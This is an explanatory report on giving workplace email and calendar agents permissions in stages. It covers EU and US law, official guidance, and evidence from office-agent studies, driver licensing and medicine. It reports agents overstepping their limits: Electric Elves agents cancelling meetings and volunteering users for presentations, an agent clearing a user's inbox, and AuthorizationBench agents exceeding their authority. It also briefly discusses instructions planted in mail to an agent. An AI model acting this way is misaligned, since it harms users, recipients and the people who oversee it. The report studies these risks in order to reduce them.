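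Suppose ten employees use the same version of an agent, and each approves about 20 internal replies a day. The rule below would let the agents send some of those replies without approval. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it in practice.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Entry test | The ten users approve 4,000 replies between them with no serious error, including any that a user caught. They also catch at least 85 of 100 planted errors. At least 30 replies cover each difficult situation, such as two colleagues with the same first name. An administrator signs the promotion. |
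| Serious error | A wrong recipient, a disclosure of confidential information, or a promise the user didn't authorise. |
| Limits | Ten unapproved replies per user per day, each to at most five colleagues who are already in the thread. No attachments and no quoted text from outsiders. A five-minute delay with a cancel button. Pay, health, discipline and legal matters still need approval. |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or immediately if the model, instructions or connectors change. Replies in the queue go back to the user for approval. |
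| Demotion | One serious error, more than four factual errors in 200 reviewed replies for two weeks running, missing log entries, or reviewers who catch less than three-quarters of planted errors. Any user or recipient can also suspend an agent until someone has looked into a complaint. |
| Return | A new entry test, starting from zero, after the employer has found and fixed the cause. |

The entry test takes 20 working days. If the users catch 85 of 100 realistic planted errors, they probably notice at least three-quarters of real ones. In that case, 4,000 approvals are equivalent to about 3,000 fully checked replies, which puts the upper limit on the serious error rate at 1 in 1,000. Each user's 400 approvals give a looser limit of 1 in 100, so a fault confined to one mailbox could easily go unnoticed.

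Going by Anthropic's and Yan's experiments, many teams would fail the planted-error test. The employer would then have to ask second readers to check the replies, or keep the approval step and accept that it offers little protection.

Even an agent that passes needs the limits. Together, the ten agents could send up to 100 unapproved replies a day. At that volume, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a serious error about once every ten working days. An employer might accept that for replies that go only to colleagues already in the thread, but not for mail to clients.

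A single serious error should suspend all ten agents, because they share a version and may share the fault. For factual errors, the rule combines the ten agents' weekly samples of 20 replies each. If the true error rate is 1%, the agents have about a 0.3% chance of going over the limit in any pair of weeks. If the rate has risen to 4%, the chance is about 80%, whether the rise took a day or three months.

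## What do laws and official guidance require?

An ordinary employer that gives its staff an email and calendar agent has few AI-specific legal duties. No general law in the EU or the United States requires it to add approval prompts for outgoing mail, review the audit trail weekly or widen the agent's permissions in stages. Older laws matter more, because data protection law limits what the agent may read and what its log may contain, and contract law can hold the employer to a promise the agent made. Stricter rules apply in some regulated industries, and in the EU they will also apply to agents that screen job applicants or allocate work.

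### When the EU AI Act's logging and oversight duties apply

The AI Act separates *providers*, who develop an AI system or put one into service under their own name, from *deployers*, who use one in their work. An employer that enables Scout or Claude is a deployer. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also covers firms outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU, so a Boston firm whose agent writes to a client in Lyon may be a deployer too. Someone who runs an agent on their own mailbox for purely personal purposes has no deployer duties.

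The Act's duties on logs and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, several of which concern employment, such as filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, monitoring staff performance, and allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. An agent that answers clients and moves meetings does none of these.

Some mailbox work comes close to the high-risk uses in Annex III, though. If a recruiter has chosen a candidate and the agent finds an interview slot, that is probably a narrow procedural task, which the Act exempts. If the agent reads incoming CVs and moves the strongest to the top, it is evaluating candidates. Passing a client's request to whoever is free is probably outside Annex III, but passing it to whoever has answered fastest in the past is probably covered, because the agent is then assigning work based on people's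 behaviour.

An employer can make a system high-risk without the provider knowing. High-risk status depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions and marketing. Under Article 25, an employer that changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than a deployer's. Regularly telling a mail agent to rank applicants might count as such a change. An administrator can reduce this risk by keeping the agent out of the recruitment mailbox.

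Four articles matter most for high-risk systems. Article 12, as adopted in 2024, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically, but it lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can override or stop them, and to help those people stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and inform workers before using it on them.

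These articles do not require a person to approve each action, and they set no review interval. However, an employer that never looked at its logs would struggle to show that it was monitoring the system.

These duties don't apply to employment systems yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reported. The European Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

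### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

The Article 50 transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* warns firms not to assume that the Omnibus postponed them along with the high-risk rules. The duty most relevant to email requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

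It is less clear when an email agent counts as interacting directly with the recipient. If an account manager reads and approves a note the agent drafted, she is arguably the one writing to the client. But if the agent settles a meeting time over four emails without her, the client is dealing with an AI and can't tell, because the emails come from her usual address.

Deployers also have duties under Article 50, but RegEd's *Securities Regulatory Roundup* (2026) lists them only for uses that rarely arise in a work mailbox, such as deepfakes, emotion recognition and unreviewed AI text on matters of public interest. However, an employer that builds its own agent and runs it under its own name is a provider and has to design the notice itself.

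### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to ordinary email agents, because almost every message contains personal data. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force.

The employer first needs a lawful basis for letting the agent read the mail. Consent rarely works, since regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, and outsiders who write in haven't been asked for theirs. Most private employers would probably rely on *legitimate interests*. They would have to show that the purpose is legitimate, that the agent needs the data for it, and that the interests of the people whose data is in the mailbox don't outweigh the employer's.

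*Data minimisation* means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. To find a free slot, an agent needs the time of a colleague's appointment, but not the fact that it is at an oncology clinic. The employer could therefore give the agent free and busy times without appointment titles. Processing health information requires an additional legal ground under Article 9.

The same principle applies to the audit trail. The GDPR sets no retention period for it, so the employer has to choose one and be able to justify it. Possible future usefulness is a weak reason to keep every message an agent has read.

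An agent's audit trail also records what the employee does. It can show what she asked for and when, and how long she looked at each prompt. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose employer had read his messages on a work account. The Romanian courts hadn't established whether the employer had told him in advance that it might read them.

An employer should therefore tell staff before managers start reading a weekly sample, or before planting test errors to see who notices them. The employer will often need a *data protection impact assessment*, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned. National law may require more. In Germany, for example, the works council has a say over technical systems that monitor employees. The AI Act lets member states keep rules that protect workers better than the Act does.

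GDPR Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Rejecting a job applicant has such an effect, but moving a meeting does not. An employer can fully automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article in a bill separate from the AI Omnibus.

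A rejection may still fall under Article 22 even if a person has to approve it. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the person's involvement must be meaningful, and they must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself when a lender relied heavily on it. If a recruiter accepts 200 proposed rejections at one second each, the employer may therefore be in the same legal position as if it had no recruiter, and the response times in the audit trail would be evidence against the employer.

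### Keeping business messages: US broker-dealers

US broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients or for themselves, must keep copies of messages about their business, whether a person or an agent wrote them. Broker-dealers must keep these records for three years and investment advisers for five, according to SIFMA (2025), an industry lobby that wants the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to narrow what firms must keep.

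The rule covers communications relating to the firm's "business as such", a phrase that isn't always clear. It clearly covers a note recommending a fund, but might not cover one that reschedules a meeting. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC planned to propose clarifying or removing this test. *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (Corso, 2026) reported that in late November the SEC told the White House it might soon propose lighter record-keeping for investment advisers. Until a change takes effect, the cautious course is to keep everything an agent sends to clients.

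FINRA, the industry body that regulates broker-dealers, also has binding rules on checking messages before they go out. A written message to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days is a "retail communication". If it recommends an investment or promotes the firm's products, a *registered principal* generally has to approve it first. Here, "principal" means a qualified supervisor at the firm, not the person the AI agent acts for. An agent that sent the same recommendation to five different customers a day would cross the threshold on the sixth day, so the software needs to count recipients over 30 days.

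FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes to let firms decide which retail communications need approval before use, partly because AI can produce so many so quickly. Firms that skip advance approval for some messages would have to train staff, monitor what goes out and keep evidence that they did both. They would remain responsible for the content, whether a person or AI wrote it. The comment period closed on 11 September.

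Firms would weigh, among other factors, the history of problems with a particular product, service or method of communication. This resembles staged trust, although the history is of the firm and its staff rather than of an agent.

In their first year, new firms must file widely distributed retail communications with FINRA at least ten days before using them. But over the past three years, about 60% of first-year filers waited at least 91 business days to file anything, so FINRA had nothing from them to review for much of the year. It now proposes to start the year at the first filing. An employer that gives an agent a 90-day trial would likewise have little to review if the agent hardly sent any mail in that time.

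FINRA also proposes to move one check from before publication to after it. Firms must currently file fund advertisements containing their own performance rankings ten business days before use. Of 1,315 such filings from 2023 to 2025, 176 (about 13%) broke the rules, a rate FINRA calls relatively low. The same rate would be far too high for an agent sending emails to the wrong people, so an employer can't adopt another field's acceptable error rate without considering how much harm each error does.

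FINRA has issued only suggestions about agents themselves. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, warns that agents may act beyond the user's authority. It suggests firms could store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and decide where a person should be involved. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert wrote that his observations on agents create no new legal requirements. In October, FINRA's chief information officer repeated that firms' supervisory duties "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

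### Who has to honour what the agent writes?

Suppose the account manager's agent tells a client that the firm will extend a 10% discount until March. She never allowed this, and the firm wants to charge the full price.

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent. A firm therefore can't present its software as a separate party that exceeded its instructions.

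Private limits often wouldn't protect a firm even if its representative were human. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a firm has to honour an unauthorised promise if its own conduct gave the other side good reason to think the person could make it. A court could apply similar reasoning to an AI agent. An email in the account manager's name from her usual address looks like a good reason, and the client can't see the agent's capability tier. A limit on discounts therefore protects the firm only if software blocks the message before it is sent.

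Electronic-transactions law also makes it hard to argue that no contract exists because no person read the message. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, a program can form a contract with a person or another program even if nobody reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the party concerned.

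The Uniform Act sometimes lets an individual undo her own mistake if she was dealing with someone else's program and had no chance to correct it. It gives no such right to a firm whose own program made the mistake. The firm has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which can help if the other side knew, or should have known, that something was wrong. A client offered a €5,000 contract for €50 probably should have known, unlike a client offered 10% off.

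An early case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned wrong information from a chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

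The tribunal decides small claims, and its rulings don't bind other courts. It also found *negligent misrepresentation* (carelessly giving someone wrong information that they rely on), not a broken contract. But the reasoning applies easily to email. The correct policy was on another page of the same website, and the tribunal saw no reason Moffatt should have known to trust one page over the other. A signature line saying that only a named person can agree prices might weaken a client's claim to a discount, but a firm shouldn't expect it to excuse wrong information.

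A supplier may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal judge ruled in July 2024 that a discrimination claim could proceed on the theory that Workday, whose software screened job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling was preliminary and doesn't release the employers from their own duties.

### Official guidance on agents

Governments and international bodies published a good deal of advice on agents in 2026. Private employers don't have to follow it, though a court or regulator might use it to judge whether an employer took reasonable care.

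Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* offers some of the most practical guidance. It asks organisations to define checkpoints where a person must approve an action, and names four triggers: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. For an email agent, these could be a contract, a permanent deletion, a sudden burst of messages and a client the user wants to handle personally. The framework also recommends giving an agent only the tools it needs and introducing agents gradually.

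In the United States, NIST launched an *AI Agent Standards Initiative* in 2026. NIST's cybersecurity centre is working on how to identify agents and check their authority, which would help distinguish an agent's messages from its user's. This work is preparation for standards that would be voluntary for most private employers.

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise starting with low-risk tasks and expanding step by step. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency says in draft guidance that each agent should have only the privileges it strictly needs. A Chinese industry alliance recommends periodic reviews of the permissions given to agents like OpenClaw.

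Financial regulators have addressed in more detail when a person should approve an action. Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services* describes how IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, sorts AI systems into four levels of human involvement. At the first level, the system can't act on its own output. At the second, it acts only if a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person objects, and at the fourth, it acts with no human involvement. An agent that delays sending an email so that a person can cancel it is at the third level. IOSCO offers these levels to help supervisors judge risk, not to tell firms when to move an agent to a level with less human involvement.

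The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, published its final guidance in October. It recommends that institutions set specific, risk-based conditions for when an agent needs human approval, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). When the draft appeared in June, Orrick (2026) noted that the board did not intend it as an international standard.

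The board also dropped a recommendation to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents reason differently from people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. By contrast, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton suggest in *Does Your AI Need a Boss?* that firms adapt the controls they use for staff, including restricting or suspending an agent that exceeds its authority.

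The two positions conflict more over expanding an agent's permissions than over reducing them. Restricting an agent that has overstepped makes sense however it reasons. But a manager who gives a reliable employee more freedom assumes that good judgment on familiar work will carry over to new work, and the board's warning is a reason to doubt that assumption for an agent.

### The Singapore Consensus on relaxing approvals

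The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, gives the clearest endorsement of staged trust. It grew out of a conference that Singapore organised in May. Its more than 100 contributors come from 13 countries and from universities, AI companies, government institutes and civil society. They include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both AI researchers, and Summer Yue, whose agent cleared her inbox in February.

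A companion report on managing the risks of agents sets out ten principles. Principle 10 covers human oversight. Because people can't approve every action as agents take on longer tasks, it recommends concentrating human decisions at defined points, according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Approval requirements "can be relaxed" if agents prove reliable, and developers should base that decision on data about the agent's performance.

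The principle doesn't specify an error rate, a trial length or a rule for reducing an agent's permissions, so an employer has to set these itself. Its supporting examples are product designs, companies' responses to a NIST consultation and research on how people use agents. None is a trial in which someone relaxed approvals and measured the effect on errors.

The document also has limited authority. The contributors describe the main report as a scientific consensus on research priorities, not a policy document, and call the companion's findings exploratory. Some of them work for companies that sell agents and would benefit from fewer approval steps. Still, agreement among so many people who often disagree is a reason to take the idea seriously. The contributors also say that governance has not yet adapted to agents gaining autonomy through good performance.

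| Text | Does it bind an employer? | Logs | Review interval | Staged permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for employment uses | Yes, kept for at least six months | Monitoring, but no interval | No |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, mainly if it is the provider | No | No | No |
| GDPR | Yes | No set log, but the employer must be able to show that it complies | No | No |
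| SEC and FINRA message rules | Yes, if it is a broker-dealer | Copies of business messages, for three years | No fixed interval for reading messages | Only for new firms, not agents |
| FINRA's 2026 suggestions on agents | No | Prompts, outputs and model versions | "Regular checks", with no interval | No |
| Financial Stability Board guidance | No | Documentation of AI use | Continuous monitoring, according to risk | No, but risk-based approval triggers |
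| Singapore's agent framework | No | Yes | Continuous monitoring | Gradual introduction |
| NIST's work on agents | No | Yes, protected from tampering | No | No |
| Joint advice from five countries' cybersecurity agencies | No | Yes | Ongoing monitoring | Start with low-risk tasks |
| Singapore Consensus companion report | No | Yes, with tampering detectable | No interval | Yes, as the agent proves reliable |

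## What evidence is there that expanding trust in stages works?

There seems to be no published controlled trial of staged trust with an email or calendar agent. The closest evidence comes from one research group's office agents in 2000 and from usage data on a coding agent. The rest comes from driving, medicine and laboratory studies of automation.

Staged trust works if it meets three conditions. It should lead to fewer serious errors than giving the agent full permission on the first day, it should take less of people's time than approving every action forever, and the person supervising the agent should still notice faults after the last promotion. An arrangement can meet one condition and fail another. For example, an agent that never leaves the approval tier may make few serious errors, but its user still has to approve every action.

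### Tests with office agents

Several studies come close to testing whether expanding trust in stages works. Maes and Kozierok's calendar agents learned when to act alone, but the users they learned from were simulated. Yan compared three ways of setting permissions, but none of them widened permissions over time. Safin and Balta describe a public body that dropped an approval step, but they give no error rates from before or after the change.

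The closest thing to a before-and-after test is Electric Elves. Researchers at the University of Southern California built the system for their own group and describe it in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. Each person had an agent called Friday that could postpone or cancel meetings, tell colleagues that its user would be late, volunteer the user for presentations, and order lunch.

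Whenever a decision came up, the first version of Friday recorded a dozen or so facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build two sets of branching rules, one to predict the user's choice and one to decide whether to act without asking. This resembles "Always allow", except that the software inferred which later cases the permission covered.

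Early tests went well, but in daily use Friday sometimes asked a question and waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then let it act alone after five minutes without an answer, and worse mistakes followed. One agent generalised too far from its examples and cancelled its user's meeting with the division director. It also volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. Another user's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. In another case, an agent postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

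The redesigned agent weighed the likely quality of a decision against the cost of delay:

`value of deciding at time t = expected quality of the decision at t − cost of keeping people waiting until t`

The agent compared whole sequences of steps. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model gave acting immediately without asking a value of 14.8. Asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277, because colleagues might be left waiting. Asking first, then acting alone if the user didn't answer, scored 41.9. A wrong cancellation carried a heavy penalty, so the agent consulted the user before cancelling. It could postpone a meeting at most three times, and users could add their own bans, such as on moving meetings to lunchtime.

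Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. The researchers report that the new version never repeated the earlier serious mistakes. Its remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes sooner than necessary.

The researchers evaluated their own system and had no comparison group. About half of the meetings were delayed, and the agents made roughly half of those changes on their own, so the record covers only around 175 autonomous delays. By the 3/n rule, 175 delays with no serious errors are still compatible with a rate of one serious error in every 60.

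The redesign also wasn't staged trust, because Friday didn't gain authority as its record grew. The first version, which turned past permissions into future ones, was closer, but it failed. Electric Elves therefore gives more support to hard limits and to weighing the harm a mistake could do than to expanding trust in stages. It also had a side effect that wouldn't appear in an error count: some users began to arrive a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

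### How trust grows in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how people loosen their control over Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns for people with around ten sessions to about 9% for experienced users. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

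Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and if it is right, people who give up approvals don't necessarily stop supervising. But the study didn't compare how often agents made serious errors with and without the extra freedom, so although it shows how trust grows, it can't show whether the agents deserved that trust.

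Trust could grow this way even if the agents had not earned it. Users whose agents ruined a project in an early session may have stopped using them, leaving mostly satisfied people in the experienced group. Claude Code also required approvals by default at the time, and some users may have wanted fewer from the start but changed the setting only later. Others may have tired of the prompts.

Interruptions are a poor measure of how well people watch for danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more steering.

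The user may improve more than the agent does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which a model rated each user's expertise at the task. The agent took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

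If the account manager gives clearer instructions after six months, her agent's record will improve even if the agent hasn't changed. Any permissions the agent gains because of that record may no longer be safe when a new colleague takes it over.

People's willingness to delegate also depends on how an answer looks. In Chiatti and colleagues' study of AI answers about videos, participants who saw an editable diagram alongside the text were far more willing to delegate than those who saw text alone. Errors also mattered, as participants in the groups that received deliberately wrong answers were less willing to delegate. The groups were small and uneven, so the size of both effects is very uncertain.

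The closest thing to outcome data in Anthropic's usage study comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models, a better product and staff with more practice could each explain both changes.

Trust is also easier to earn in coding than in correspondence, because a programmer can test code before releasing it, while a user has no way to test an apology to a client before sending it. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, almost half concerned software. Only 0.8% of actions in the sample appeared irreversible, but Anthropic's example of one, sending an email to a customer, is routine for an agent that handles client mail.

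### Young drivers

Governments have staged permissions for new drivers for decades. Under graduated driver licensing, a teenager first drives with a supervisor, then alone but with limits on night driving or young passengers, and later without restrictions. Cochrane's *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* reviewed 34 studies, all with positive findings. Five of them measured first-year changes in crashes per head of population among 16-year-olds, and found reductions of 8% to 27%, with a median of 15.5%. The programmes differed too much for the reviewers to combine the results or say which restrictions helped most.

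Studies of licensing laws are mostly observational, because a law usually applies to a whole state at once. *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents* combined five studies and found 19% fewer road accidents, but rated the evidence low quality. It classes two of the five as randomised trials, whereas *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* found no randomised data in the reviews of licensing laws it covered.

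Staged licensing could reduce crashes because teenagers drive better or because they drive less. McKnight, Peck and Foss (2002), in *Graduated driver licensing*, conclude that longer learner periods work partly by improving performance and partly by delaying the licence. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022), which followed 136,643 people, provides some evidence on skill. Applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to go through staged licensing and compulsory training, did better in the licence exam than applicants aged 18 to 24, who were exempt. Because the younger group had both, the comparison can't separate the effect of the stages from that of the training.

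If the stages produced much better drivers, the benefit should last after the restrictions end. Masten, Foss and Marshall looked for a lasting benefit in data on fatal crashes across all 50 US states and Washington, DC, from 1986 to 2007. They compared strong programmes, which restricted both night driving and passengers, with having no such programme. The table uses their results as given in the State of Connecticut's *Journal of the American Medical Association Issues Report on 16-to-19-Year-Old Drivers* (2011).

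| Age | Fatal-crash rate under strong programmes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26% lower | 35% to 16% lower |
| 17 | 9% lower | 17% lower to 1% higher |
| 18 | 12% higher | 1% to 23% higher |
| 19 | 5% higher | 2% lower to 13% higher |
| 16 to 19 combined | 3% lower | 8% lower to 3% higher |

The gain at age 16 largely disappears over the four years. MDedge reported that, for weak and strong programmes together, the researchers estimated 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers since 1996 but 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds, a net reduction of 262 across those two ages.

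The researchers didn't know why the rate rose at 18, when the restrictions no longer apply, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*. Some teenagers may put off getting a licence until they can skip the stages. Others may reach 18 with too little practice at night or with friends in the car.

Either problem could arise with email. An employee who finds the stages tedious may connect a personal agent without them. And if an agent answered only colleagues while someone was checking its work, nobody will have seen how it handles an angry client. An employer that counted errors only during the early stages would miss both problems.

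The driving studies are better evidence for narrow permissions than for expanding them on merit. A ban on night driving can prevent crashes however badly a 16-year-old drives, and she then gains permissions mainly by getting older and waiting. McKnight and colleagues also report benefits from making the full licence depend on a clean driving record, which is closer to staged trust, but the crash figures above cover whole programmes, so they don't show the effect of that rule alone.

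### Trainee doctors and clinical AI

Medical training expands trust one task at a time. In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed *entrustable professional activities*, units of work that a supervisor can hand over once a trainee is ready. A trainee first observes the activity, then performs it with a supervisor present, then with one quickly available, then unsupervised, and finally supervises others. The same trainee may admit patients alone but still need a supervisor in the room for a difficult procedure. Giving each kind of email action its own permission tier follows the same idea.

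The scheme is well developed, but research on it seems to have dealt mostly with how supervisors judge trainees, and much less with the outcome that matters here, which is whether patients come to less harm than under other kinds of training.

The comparison is still useful because supervisors consider not only a trainee's skill but also whether the trainee is honest about mistakes and asks for help in time. Current agents do poorly on this, and those that overstepped in AuthorizationBench often asked too late. A promotion test could therefore score both when the agent asks and whether its messages are correct.

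*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes a similar approach for AI in hospitals, with three levels of authority. At the first, the system only detects discrepancies and raises alerts. At the second, it makes recommendations that a person reviews. At the third, it may take part directly in a few clearly defined tasks under continued supervision. The system moves up a level only when there is evidence that its behaviour is stable and safe, including the results of real reviews.

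Zabolotnii and colleagues propose a framework but don't report a trial of it. They identify two obstacles to saving time. Doctors still have to verify well-written AI text because they remain legally responsible for it, and a system that raises too many false alarms overloads the people who check them. A firm that has to honour what its agent promises has a similar reason to keep checking.

### What happens to the supervisor

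The strongest evidence against widening permissions comes from laboratory studies of people who supervise automation. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the system worked, but they coped worse when it failed and had a poorer grasp of what was going on.

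The harm was most likely where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. An email agent does this when it begins proposing replies as well as summarising messages, long before it is allowed to send anything alone. The account manager could therefore lose track of her client correspondence at a tier that looks safe because she still approves every draft.

Most of these experiments used simulated control tasks and compared fixed levels of automation, so they don't show what happens when a person gives up control gradually. A gradual handover might give her more time to learn where the agent fails, but it might also make her complacent before the agent gets its widest permissions. An employer therefore can't assume that a supervisor who caught most planted errors before the agent's permissions were expanded will catch as many six months later.

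### Copied, updated and attacked

Teenagers become better drivers with a year of practice, but an agent doesn't necessarily improve by handling more mail, because in most products the underlying model stays the same until its maker replaces it. Saved notes, better instructions and a more skilful user can help. Otherwise, the employer mainly learns from a trial period how good the agent already was, so a longer trial is a reason to trust the agent more only if somebody checks the results.

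Mailboxes that run the same version of an agent can pool their records. But if an employer promotes that version in a thousand mailboxes at once and it has a hidden fault, all of them will have the fault. Driver licensing does not carry this risk, because drivers are not identical copies.

Updates weaken the comparison further because an agent may have a new model from one day to the next, while an 18-year-old driver keeps the same brain and habits.

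Email agents face attackers, and this is the hardest difference from learner drivers to allow for. Bad weather is no more likely after a driver passes her test, but someone who wants a firm's price list can wait until its agent may send mail alone, then try one planted instruction after another until something works. Thousands of ordinary messages handled without an error are weak evidence of how the agent would respond to such an attack. Deliberate attacks in a test mailbox are better evidence, although they cover only the methods the testers thought of.

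Restricting what an agent can do reduces harm even if the agent never improves, just as a ban on night driving does with drivers.

### Is thin evidence enough to go ahead?

An employer has to choose some approach, and the alternatives to staged trust are also poorly tested. Requiring approval permanently depends on people reading the prompts, and Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do that when a dangerous command appeared. Granting full permission from the first day depends on the agent being as good as its maker claims.

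No trial is needed to show that starting with narrow permissions limits the harm from an unreliable agent. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one of every 100 messages and sends 40 a day. With full permission, it sends about eight bad messages in the first 20 working days. If the user has to approve each message and catches half of the bad ones, four go out, and because of the four she caught, she doesn't expand the agent's permissions. The drawback is that the user of a good agent also has to answer a month of prompts.

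Stages also give the user time to learn how her agent behaves, as Maes and Kozierok argued, and they require the employer to decide in advance what counts as failure.

The objections to staged trust mostly concern the later promotions. A good record can be misleading, as Yue found when her agent moved from a toy inbox to her real one. Each promotion also removes some of the checks that would reveal a mistake, so the record tends to look better just as it becomes less reliable. It is also easier to promote an agent than to demote it, because makers have a commercial interest in agents that run with fewer interruptions and users soon get used to the convenience.

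Staged trust may also save little time. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt. At that rate, a user whose agent may send ten replies a day without approval saves under seven minutes a week, while a colleague who reads a weekly sample of 20 messages spends 20 minutes on it. Unless that review would happen anyway, staged trust at this tier takes more time than it saves. This calculation leaves out interruptions and messages that wait hours for approval, which may matter more to a busy user than the seconds saved.

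An employer could also set narrow limits once and never widen them. That would give it most of the protection of the first stage without having to test whether the agent is ready for more permissions. The agent would never take over more of the work, but for many mailboxes the extra help may not be worth the risk. Current evidence supports starting an agent with few permissions much more strongly than it supports adding more later.

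### A trial that would test it

Even for drivers, researchers have found it easier to randomise training than the stages of licensing. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a planned trial in Pennsylvania that randomly assigns learners to professional driving lessons, online hazard training or an online safety course unrelated to hazards, with 333 in each group. All the learners go through the state's staged licensing. An employer or an agent's maker could randomise the stages for an email agent, because it controls the agent's permissions directly.

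The trial could use teams of ten people who share an agent version and limit the agents to internal replies at first. Randomising teams instead of individuals makes colleagues less likely to compare notes and copy each other's settings. Each team would join one of three arms for 120 working days, or about six months.

| Arm | How it starts | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent approval | A person approves every reply | No change |
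| Immediate permission | The agent may send ten replies a day per user without approval | No change |
| Staged trust | A person approves every reply | The agent gets the same ten replies a day if it passes a 20-day entry test, and loses them if it breaks the demotion rules |

In every arm, the software would mark the first ten replies each day that qualify for sending without approval, and the researchers would compare only those. The analysis must keep teams whose agents fail the entry test in the staged arm, because dropping them would leave only agents that had already done well.

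The main outcome would be the share of sent replies with an error someone has to correct, such as a wrong time, recipient or commitment. Assessors who don't know which arm a reply came from would check a random sample from the last 60 days, when the staged agents have had time to reach their final tier. The researchers should also count errors over all 120 days, because the last 60 days alone would leave out the early harm that staging prevents, just as a crash count that stopped at age 17 would have left out young drivers' later crashes.

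Suppose 1% of replies contain such an error under immediate permission and staging halves that to 0.5%. The number of teams needed in each arm is

`teams = 1 + 7.84 × [(a + b)/m + k² × (a² + b²)] / (a − b)²`

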